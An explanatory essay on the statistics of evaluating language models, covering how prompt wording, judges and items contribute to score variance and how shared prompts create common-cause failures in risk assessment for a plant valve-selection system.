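Test theorists were slow to treat the questions on a test, and not just the people taking it, as a sample. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, quoted in *Educational Measurement* (2026), traced the change to Lord's 1955 work on "random parallel tests." In 1972 Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, which estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores and uses those estimates to plan better tests. Several recent studies apply this theory to language models.

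### How many prompts a reliable average needs

A tester runs a model on *N* items under each of *V* prompt variants and averages all the results. If the items and variants are random samples and the sources of variation are independent, the variance of that average is

variance = item/*N* + prompt/*V* + interaction/(*NV*) + residual/(*NV*)

Each word in the formula stands for a variance. The item variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and the prompt variance because some variants raise or lower accuracy on the whole test. The interaction is between item and prompt, and the residual is random variation between runs. The formula divides each variance by the number of separate draws in the average, which is *NV* for combinations of item and variant but only *V* for variants.

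In an invented example with 1,000 items, a model gets about 81% of answers right, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between prompt variants (√0.0009 = 0.03).

| Source | Variance | Contribution with 1 variant | Contribution with 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.10 | 0.000100 | 0.000100 |
| Prompt variants | 0.0009 | 0.000900 | 0.000090 |
| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.000030 | 0.000003 |
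| Residual | 0.02 | 0.000020 | 0.000002 |
| Total | | 0.001050 | 0.000195 |
| Standard error (square root of the total) | | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |

The prompt variance is by far the smallest of the four, yet with one variant it makes up 86% of the total.

Most testers who report a standard error divide the standard deviation of the results by √*N*. With one prompt, that gives √(0.15/1,000), or 1.2 points, where 0.15 is the sum of the item, interaction and residual variances. This leaves out the prompt variance, because a poor prompt lowers all the results together and doesn't add to the differences between them. A 95% interval based on 1.2 points would contain the true average over prompts only about 54% of the time.

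Adding more test items makes this worse. With 10,000 items and one prompt, the reported standard error falls to 0.4 points while the real one stays at 3.0, and the confidence interval contains the true average only about 20% of the time.

The tester can reduce the standard error without collecting more answers by splitting the original 1,000 items into ten groups of 100 and giving each group a different variant. The standard error then falls from 3.2 points to 1.5. If every item had its own independently drawn variant, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the usual formula would be correct.

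#### A population of questions

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarises its guide to the statistics of AI testing, AI 800-3. The guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. The usual formula for confidence intervals is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for random variation in which questions are chosen, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

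The guide recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that the mixed model often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic puzzles, but they were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic puzzle.

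The population in this work consists of questions. A tester who wants to generalise to other wordings has to sample those too.

### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the formula to the whole testing procedure under the name "total evaluation error". The tester first runs a small pilot that tries every combination of item, prompt variant, temperature and model several times. The tester then fits a statistical model to estimate the variance from each source and each pair of sources. The tester can use these estimates to predict the standard error of an untried design and to decide whether to collect the next thousand answers from new items, new wordings or repeats.

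Messing treats items and prompts as random, because evaluators usually want a result that would also hold for other items and prompts they might have drawn. Models are fixed, because evaluators choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of models. Temperature is also fixed, like the dose in a drug trial.

Other questions call for the opposite choice. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) kept the prompt fixed and had models from seven developers rate company earnings calls. They treated the developers as a sample because they wanted to know whether a finding depends on which model a researcher uses. Only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. For a plant with only one model installed, Messing's choice fits better.

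#### Safety ratings

Messing's safety test used 141 responses that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models rated each response as safe or unsafe, under several wordings of the judging instructions. The table shows the main contributions to the variance of the average rating.

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
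| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | under 0.5% |

A rewording made some judges stricter relative to others, as the second-to-last row shows. These shifts largely cancelled out across the panel, so wording looks irrelevant in the last row. They would not cancel out for an evaluator using a single judge.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running all five wordings eight times with each judge would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

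#### MMLU

MMLU questions have known answers, so no judge is needed. Messing tested three models on 200 questions, with four prompt variants and three temperatures, and ran each combination eight times. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and everything involving the prompt accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four variants.

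That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between variants, compared with 3 in the worked example. If so, the true standard error for 1,000 items and one prompt would be about 1.4 points, and the usual estimate of 1.2 would be nearly right. But four variants are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If accuracies are normally distributed, an observed 0.7 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6.

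Messing also compared ways of allocating a fixed number of answers. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on the pilot. Most of the extra error came from repeating questions instead of adding new ones. Asking each question once under one prompt did well until the 200 questions ran out. After that, only the design with several prompts kept improving, and it eventually halved the error. A tester with thousands of unused questions would gain less from extra prompts, at least when the prompts differ as little as these did.

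The advantage is larger where wording and judges matter more. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches.

#### When the prompt is a whole program

An AI agent's scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Messing counts different scaffolds as prompt variants. This stretches the term, because a scaffold with better tools can make a task easier, but the arithmetic is the same.

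Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply it to 22 agent benchmarks. They measure reliability from 0 to 1 as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Rankings of specific model-scaffold pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models alone, for use with any scaffold, scored 0.15 to 0.84. Most of the benchmarks they examined in detail had only two or three scaffolds, and even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. Similarly, testing models on a thousand questions under one prompt does not remove the error that comes from the choice of prompt.

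### Why one study finds 2.7% and another finds half

Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. The share was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU it was more than half across all models, while Messing found a share of 2.7% on the same benchmark.

The two percentages measure different things. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of single answers, each scored 0 or 1, into two parts:

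total variance = variance between items' average scores + average variance within an item

They attribute the whole second part to the prompt, but it includes random variation between runs as well as the prompt's general effect and the item-by-prompt interaction. For a model that guessed at random on every question, the share attributed to the prompt would be close to 100%, even if wording had no effect on the model.

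Messing's percentage describes the variance of an average. The invented components from the worked example show how much this matters:

| Variance of | Items | Prompt alone | Interaction and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 66% | 0.6% | 33% |
| An average over 200 items and 4 variants | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| An average over 1,000 items and 1 variant | 10% | 86% | 5% |

Romanou and colleagues' method would give a prompt share of 34%, the sum of the last two columns in the top row. Nearly all of that comes from answers that change in both directions, and these changes mostly cancel out in an average. The prompt's general effect, however, makes up a larger share of an average than of a single answer.

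Averaging therefore explains only part of the gap. Messing's share is as low as 2.7% partly because the four variants differed little in accuracy. They were clean versions of the instructions, while Brittlebench's variants include typos, missing words and rows of quotation marks.

The single-answer figure is more relevant to the valve decision, while the variance of an average matters to someone estimating an error rate over many alarms.

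### Prompts against chance

To separate the effect of the prompt from random variation, Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, the choice of model 41%, and differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model 11%. The prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while differences between runs explained 34%. With only one run of each prompt, differences in the number of ideas would therefore have come mostly from the choice of model and chance.

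The 36% doesn't measure prompt sensitivity as defined here, because five of the ten prompts changed the task by using a deliberate strategy, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid obvious ideas. Only four others made small edits such as rephrasing or adding typos. The study also warns against the fixed-effect fallacy, but its own sample contains only one item because all ten prompts concerned the same object.

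These shares depend heavily on the task. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting strategy together reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, so averaging over more prompts would not have removed it.

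### Estimating the whole distribution

Testers sometimes need a measure other than the average over prompts. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate the accuracy of every template in a large set. They suggest using the 5% quantile, the accuracy that all but the worst 5% of templates reach, as a guide to what an inexperienced user might get. The 95% quantile would represent an expert prompt writer.

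Running 100 templates on every question would cost 100 times as much as a normal test. Their method, PromptEval, uses a small part of those combinations:

1. Pick pairs of template and question at random, balanced so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. Run the model on those pairs and fit a formula from educational testing, P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). Here θ is how well the template works and β is how hard the question is.
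3. For each template, combine the observed results with predicted probabilities for the questions it has not been paired with.
4. Sort the estimated accuracies to obtain the distribution.

If a template has θ = 2, the model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one with β = 2. With a weaker template at θ = 1, the chances are 73% and 27%.

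On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of performance across 100 prompt templates using only as many model answers as two ordinary tests would need, so each template was tested on about 2% of the questions. This makes the sampling approach practical, and it gives a risk analyst a distribution to use in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

In its simplest form, though, the formula assumes that a better template is better on every question. It has no term for item-by-prompt interaction, which Sadrieh found to be about half of the variation within items. This omission has a limited effect on a template's estimated average, because each template is tested on a balanced random selection of questions. But it makes the formula unreliable for predicting how a template will do on one particular alarm message.

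### Are the variants exchangeable?

Treating prompt variants as a random sample assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that the tester has no reason, before seeing any results, to expect one to do better than another. To meet this assumption in practice, Messing requires all variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

The results depend heavily on these conditions. Messing's MMLU test originally had a fifth variant, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it were unfinished, and Messing excluded it because it violated the rule on answer format. Including it and counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

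The exclusion is reasonable for a study of wording, since deleting an instruction changes the task. But if a plant's staff sometimes forget to include that instruction, and the system cuts off long replies, the resulting failures belong in the accident calculation. Each percentage is correct only for the set of prompts used to calculate it, not for the models in general.

Damaged words also break exchangeability, because a tester has good reason to expect a badly misspelled prompt to do worse than a clean one. The tester can fix this by sorting the variants into groups, such as clean and misspelled, estimating an average for each group, and treating the variants as random only within their group. The group is then a fixed effect and the variant a random effect. This brings back the idea of a rated defect, but only where the direction of the effect is known.

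### Which prompts do people actually write?

*ReliableEval* (2025) defines the population as all changes to a dataset's prompts that preserve their meaning. This definition specifies which prompts are possible but not how likely each one is, and an average needs both. Weighting them equally would not work, because there are far more ways to misspell a question than to spell it correctly, and nearly every prompt in the sample would contain typos.

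In practice, researchers write a program that generates variants, so their results describe performance on that program's output. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is surely more than most technicians would make. Its machine-written paraphrases are probably tidier than a technician's messages during an alarm. The typo rate exaggerates the difficulty of real prompts and the paraphrases understate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

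Software engineers solved the equivalent problem for ordinary programs with the operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. A program's reliability can differ between groups of users because they use different parts of it.

#### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* applies this idea in a method called HIP-LLM. If tasks are independent draws from the operational profile and each has a 98% chance of success, the chance that ten tasks all succeed, which is the reliability over ten tasks, is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

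The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain, using results from other subdomains in the same domain when data are scarce. It then weights each rate by the share of users' tasks that fall in that subdomain. If the shares are uncertain, the analyst can specify a distribution for them.

HIP-LLM also accounts for uncertainty about the analyst's starting beliefs by using a range of them. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads in three of ten tosses. One set of starting beliefs gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36. The full range gives an interval, which the paper reports as 0.31 to 0.38, although the stated range of beliefs works out to 0.29 to 0.43. The interval narrows as more results come in.

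The subdomains are subjects, but an analyst could use kinds of wording instead. Here is an invented profile for messages to the valve system:

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 2% |
| With typos | 9% | 4% |
| Pasted inside quotation marks | 1% | 30% |

If three kinds of prompt wording make up 90%, 9% and 1% of use, and a model's error rates on them are 2%, 4% and 30%, its overall error rate in use is 0.9 × 2% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.5%. A researcher who tested the three kinds equally often would report 12% for the same model, nearly five times as much.

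The shares are hard to estimate. The paper points to OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT, which can help with the mix of tasks. Estimating the mix of wordings would require logs of real messages, which a new system doesn't have. Messages from drills on a simulator might be the best substitute. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new chat, with no memory of earlier tasks. In a long conversation, one misunderstanding can affect everything that follows, and the paper leaves such cases to other methods.

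### An average can hide a rare, very bad prompt

If 99% of variants have an error rate of 1% and the remaining 1% have an error rate of 50%, the average error rate is 1.49%, and about a third of all errors come from the worst 1% of variants.

A tester who draws ten variants has a 90% chance of missing the bad kind. The measured error rate would then be about 1%, with almost no variation between prompts and therefore a narrow interval. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad variant, the tester would need to draw about 300. PromptEval's 5% quantile would not reveal the problem either, because fewer than 5% of the variants are bad.

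Brittlebench reports a case of one harmful variant among harmless ones. Adding five spaces at each end of the prompt did not change Qwen3 8B's accuracy, and five line breaks lowered it by less than 2 points, but five quotation marks lowered it by 16. The three accuracies average 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would suggest that most kinds of padding give accuracy near 72.5%, but none of these three did.

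Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for rare failures. A search for the worst layouts, such as FormatSpread's, is more likely to find them, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in use. An analyst can search for bad variants first and then check the logs for how often people write that way. If quotation marks are the cause, the designer can have the software strip them before the message reaches the model. An analyst couldn't identify that repair from the average of 1.49%, since the average would be the same if every variant failed 1.49% of the time.

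## Fixed prompts, varying users and failures that share a cause

Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.091 with one wording in ten and 0.001 with the other nine. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. A plant that sends the model 10,000 requests, with a wording drawn at random for each, can expect about 100 errors, give or take 20. If the plant instead draws one wording and uses it for every request, there is a 90% chance of about 10 errors and a 10% chance of about 910. The expected number is still 100, but neither outcome is close to it.

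*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls uncertainty epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Uncertainty from the wording is therefore aleatory for the plant that keeps changing its prompt and epistemic for the plant that uses a fixed one. The label also depends on the purpose of the analysis.

### Three deployments

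| Deployment | What varies between requests | What is merely unknown | Uncertainty about wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt, run thousands of times | The alarm messages and the random draw of tokens | The model's error rate with this prompt | Epistemic |
| Users who write their own messages | The wording and the situation | How often users write each kind of message | Aleatory, but the mix of wordings is epistemic |
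| Agents that write instructions for other agents | The instructions, from one run to the next | Which instructions the writing agent tends to produce | Aleatory between runs, but agents in one run may share a wording |

The wording of a fixed prompt isn't random, so the analyst can measure the prompt's error rate by running it on a few thousand test messages. An average over 100 other wordings doesn't measure that rate. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, an NRC training lecture, similarly warns that pooling equipment data from many plants increases confidence in the estimate for all plants, but not necessarily in the estimate for the one under study.

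Some randomness remains even when the software always picks the most probable token. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points.

When technicians write their own messages, nobody can predict how the next one will be worded, but an analyst can learn the mix of wordings from logs. Whether uncertainty is labeled aleatory or epistemic also depends on the question. In the NRC lecture's example, the growth of a crack in a weld depends on local conditions such as the copper content. Those conditions are aleatory for a randomly chosen spot, because they follow a statistical distribution, but epistemic for a particular spot, because someone could in principle measure them. Similarly, the wording of the next message from any technician is aleatory, but one technician's habit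 of always pasting alarms inside quotation marks is epistemic, because the analyst can find out about it.

Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often using tools. A coordinating agent may split a job and write instructions for other agents. The designer can run the coordinator thousands of times and collect its instructions, which is easier than guessing how technicians write. The sample represents only the situations the designer thought to simulate and the current version of the coordinator. An instruction that names the wrong valve is a separate failure, as it was for prompts that people write.

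AI researchers disagree about the labels too. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues class uncertainty from prompt templates as epistemic in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), because trying other templates can reduce it. They say the boundary between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends on which experiments are available. They criticise a 2024 paper by Hou and colleagues for classing the uncertainty from ambiguous questions as aleatory while proposing to reduce it by asking users what they meant.

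This view fits a fixed prompt well but users' messages less well, because nobody can test a message before it is written. But if the system can ask a technician which valve they mean, some of that uncertainty becomes reducible too.

### Two calls that share a prompt

For a single call to the model, the label makes no difference, because the probability of an error is 0.01 either way. It matters when an accident requires two errors. Suppose two calls choose a valve separately, and the crew opens the wrong one only if both calls are wrong. An analyst who treats the calls as independent gets a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001. But if the calls share a prompt, they both have a good wording or both have the bad one:

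0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.00083

The two calls now fail together about eight times as often. In the cooling-pipe example, the accident frequency would rise from 1 × 10⁻⁹ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The calculation assumes that errors are independent once the wording is fixed.

The general rule is

P(both fail) = (mean error rate)² + variance of the error rate between prompts

Here the standard deviation between prompts is 0.027, and 0.01² + 0.027² gives the same 0.00083. An analyst who knows only the mean can't do this calculation. The gap widens with more calls. The probability that three calls with the same prompt all fail is 0.000075, which is 75 times the figure for independent calls.

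The first failure raises the chance that the wording is the bad one from 10% to 91%, so the probability that the second call fails rises from 0.01 to 0.083. If the analyst already knew which wording was in use, the first failure would not change the probability of a second. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent in this way, and that an analyst who models it wrongly may miss the dependence.

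### Common causes in equipment and people

In a common-cause failure, several components fail for the same reason. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, lists what can link components: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Two copies of a model share a design, and if they are given the same prompt, they also share instructions.

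The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If each of two components fails with probability *Q*, then

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*

The shared-prompt figure of 0.00083 corresponds to a β of about 0.074. But using that β for three calls gives 0.00074, which is ten times too high, because the beta-factor model assumes that the shared cause disables every component, while the bad wording makes each call fail only 9% of the time. The handbook describes a more flexible model with a separate parameter for how often a shared failure extends to a third component.

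Using different equipment helps only if it differs in the part that fails. In 1998, packing failed at the Sequoyah plant in pumps driven by electric motors and in those driven by steam turbines. Two language models from different companies could fail together if they receive the same ambiguous prompt. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events and found that only about a tenth involved similar components in different reactor units. For now, its analysts multiply the common-cause parameters between units by 0.1. Counting the errors that different models share could support a similar factor for prompts.

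Human reliability analysis (HRA) has its own rules for dependence between actions. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) assigns a failure probability of 1 to the second of two actions when both use the same procedure, the first is likely to fail because that procedure is ambiguous or incorrect, and there is no opportunity to recover in between.

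That would be too severe for the shared prompt in the example, where the second call fails with a probability of 0.083. THERP, the older HRA method, has five levels of dependence. For an action with a basic error probability of 0.01, low dependence raises that to about 0.06 and moderate dependence to about 0.15, so the example falls between them. Complete dependence is right if both calls process the same alarm with the same prompt and the software gives identical output each time.

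The NRC handbook explains that analysts can also account for dependence by adjusting a performance-shaping factor (PSF) that two actions share. With language models, an analyst who rates a prompt as poor would raise the error rate of every call that uses it. This method misses unnoticed defects. As a safeguard, the handbook cites a recommended minimum of 10⁻⁵ for the combined probability of several human failures in one accident sequence, unless there is good evidence of little or no dependence. A similar minimum for model calls would stop an analyst from multiplying five error rates of 0.01 and reporting the result, 10⁻¹⁰.

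### Designing against shared failures

#### Test the prompt that will run

In the example, 50 correct answers in a row lower the chance that the installed wording is the bad one from 10% to about 0.1%. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, note that in current HRA practice, a person's success on one action does not lower the error probability of the next. For a fixed prompt, successes do justify lowering the error probability, as long as the test messages resemble real ones and neither the prompt nor the model changes.

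Proving a low error rate takes far more tests. Even 3,000 correct answers in a row show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.001. A tester who picks the best of several prompts should test it again on new messages, since some of its lead may be luck.

A designer can compare templates before anyone has labelled the right answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a 2022 method by Sorensen and colleagues, which prefers templates whose answers are confident on each message but varied across messages. It scores a template by its mutual information:

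score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. If a template makes the model 90% sure of valve A on half the messages and 90% sure of valve B on the rest, its score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A template that makes it 90% sure of A on every message scores 0. Sorensen and colleagues found that high-scoring templates improved performance, but a template also scores high if it makes the model confidently swap A and B.

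#### Reword and take a majority vote

A system can also ask the question in three wordings and use the most common answer. For a choice between two valves, the example gives:

| Method | Probability of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| One call | 0.01 |
| Majority of three calls with one shared wording | 0.0023 |
| Majority of three calls with separately drawn wordings | 0.0003 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that all messages are equally hard. If half of the errors come from messages that the model gets wrong in every wording, voting can't correct that half, and the error probability stays at 0.005 or above. Voting also couldn't have changed the result on the 52% of GPQA questions that had the same verdict under all of Hua and colleagues' templates.

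A vote can even raise the error rate. A wrong majority requires at least two wrong answers out of three, so the vote's error rate can be up to 1.5 times the average error rate of the three wordings. It reaches that limit when the errors fall in pairs on the same messages.

The rewording can also introduce errors. If one paraphrase in 20 is faulty, at least two of three will be faulty about 0.7% of the time. Not every faulty paraphrase leads to a wrong answer, but 0.7% is high for a system with a target error rate of 0.1%. People can check the three versions of a fixed prompt once, but a model has to paraphrase users' messages while the system is running.

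In Messing's work, using a pilot study to decide how to distribute calls raised agreement with human voters on individual Chatbot Arena matches by 5.5 points. This gain can't be credited to rewording alone, because the pilot could also spread calls over several judge models, and the choice of judge was usually the larger source of variation. Voting across wordings can't remove a bias that they all share, such as GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to affirm the question.

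#### Reorder the options

Asking the same question with the options in several orders, then combining the answers, can cancel a model's preference for the first option. PriDe does this with less computation when the model's probabilities are available. The benefit depends on how much of that preference the model still has. GPT-6.1 Sol showed none in Ok and colleagues' test, so reordering the options would help its users no more than repeating the question unchanged.

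Changing the prompt once is sometimes better than voting. Su and colleagues' fix for unusual separators, for example, needs no extra calls.

### Rated factors with a random term

An analyst can combine the PSF approach with sampling. Features that meet the four conditions for a PSF get a multiplier, and a random term covers everything else about the wording:

odds of an error = base odds × multiplier for each rated defect × *e*^*u*

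The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). They are close to *p* when errors are rare, and they never give a probability above 1. Each wording has its own value of *u*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose the typical error rate of a clean prompt is 0.002, typos double it, and σ is 1. About two-thirds of clean wordings then have error rates between 0.0007 and 0.0054. The mean error rate is about 0.0033 for clean prompts and 0.0066 for prompts with typos. Two calls that share a wording fail together about *e*^(σ²) = 2.7 times as often as independent calls.

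The three deployments differ in when *u* changes:

- A fixed prompt has one value of *u*, which testing can estimate.
- With users' messages, each new wording has a new value, though messages from the same person may have similar ones.
- When a coordinating agent sends the same instruction to several agents, they all share one value, and the next run may have another.

The analyst also needs to keep this variation separate from uncertainty about σ and the multipliers. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe models with two layers, an outer one for what the analyst doesn't know and an inner one for random variation. Applied to users' messages, a simulation would run as follows:

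1. Draw a value for σ and for each multiplier from the range that the data allow.
2. Draw a value of *u* for each wording, and use it in every call that shares the wording.
3. Calculate the accident frequency, averaging over many draws of *u*.
4. Repeat from the first step to get a distribution of frequencies.

For a fixed prompt, *u* moves to the outer layer because it is unknown but doesn't vary. When data are very scarce, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues suggest using upper and lower bounds instead of a full distribution.

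Risk analysts already do something similar for equipment. If several components' failure rates come from the same data, analysts use the same drawn rate for all of them in the simulation, because separate draws would make the mean accident frequency too low. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation" in its guidance.

#### The cost in data

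Measuring an error rate of 0.002 to within about 20% takes roughly 25 errors, or 12,500 calls. For 30 wordings, that is 375,000 calls, not counting tests of typos or other rated defects. The tester would need to repeat much of this work for each new model. Even then, if the tester estimated σ as 1 from the 30 wordings, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.8 and 1.3. Across that range, two calls that share a wording would fail together 1.9 to 6 times as often as two independent calls.

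#### Who might object

Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that treating components as correlated because their failure rates come from a common distribution is too conservative, and they prefer to assume no correlation. That assumption is reasonable for two pumps, each of which may have its own true failure rate, and perhaps for two differently worded prompts. It is much harder to justify for two calls to the same model with the same prompt, because they have the same error rate.

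Some readers may distrust the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A National Academies panel on earthquake risk called it ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic. The panel warned that equally valid models could lead to different decisions, so analysts should explain their choice of model. For prompts, analysts can do this by stating who writes the wording, how often it changes and which calls share it.

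An engineer with a single fixed prompt does not need the random term if they test that prompt enough times and the tests cover the messages the system will receive.

The formula also leaves out item-by-prompt interaction, since it gives a wording the same effect on every alarm. Two calls that process the same alarm with the same prompt share that interaction, so they will fail together more often than the formula predicts. Adding a term for it would require running many alarms under many wordings, with several runs of each pairing.
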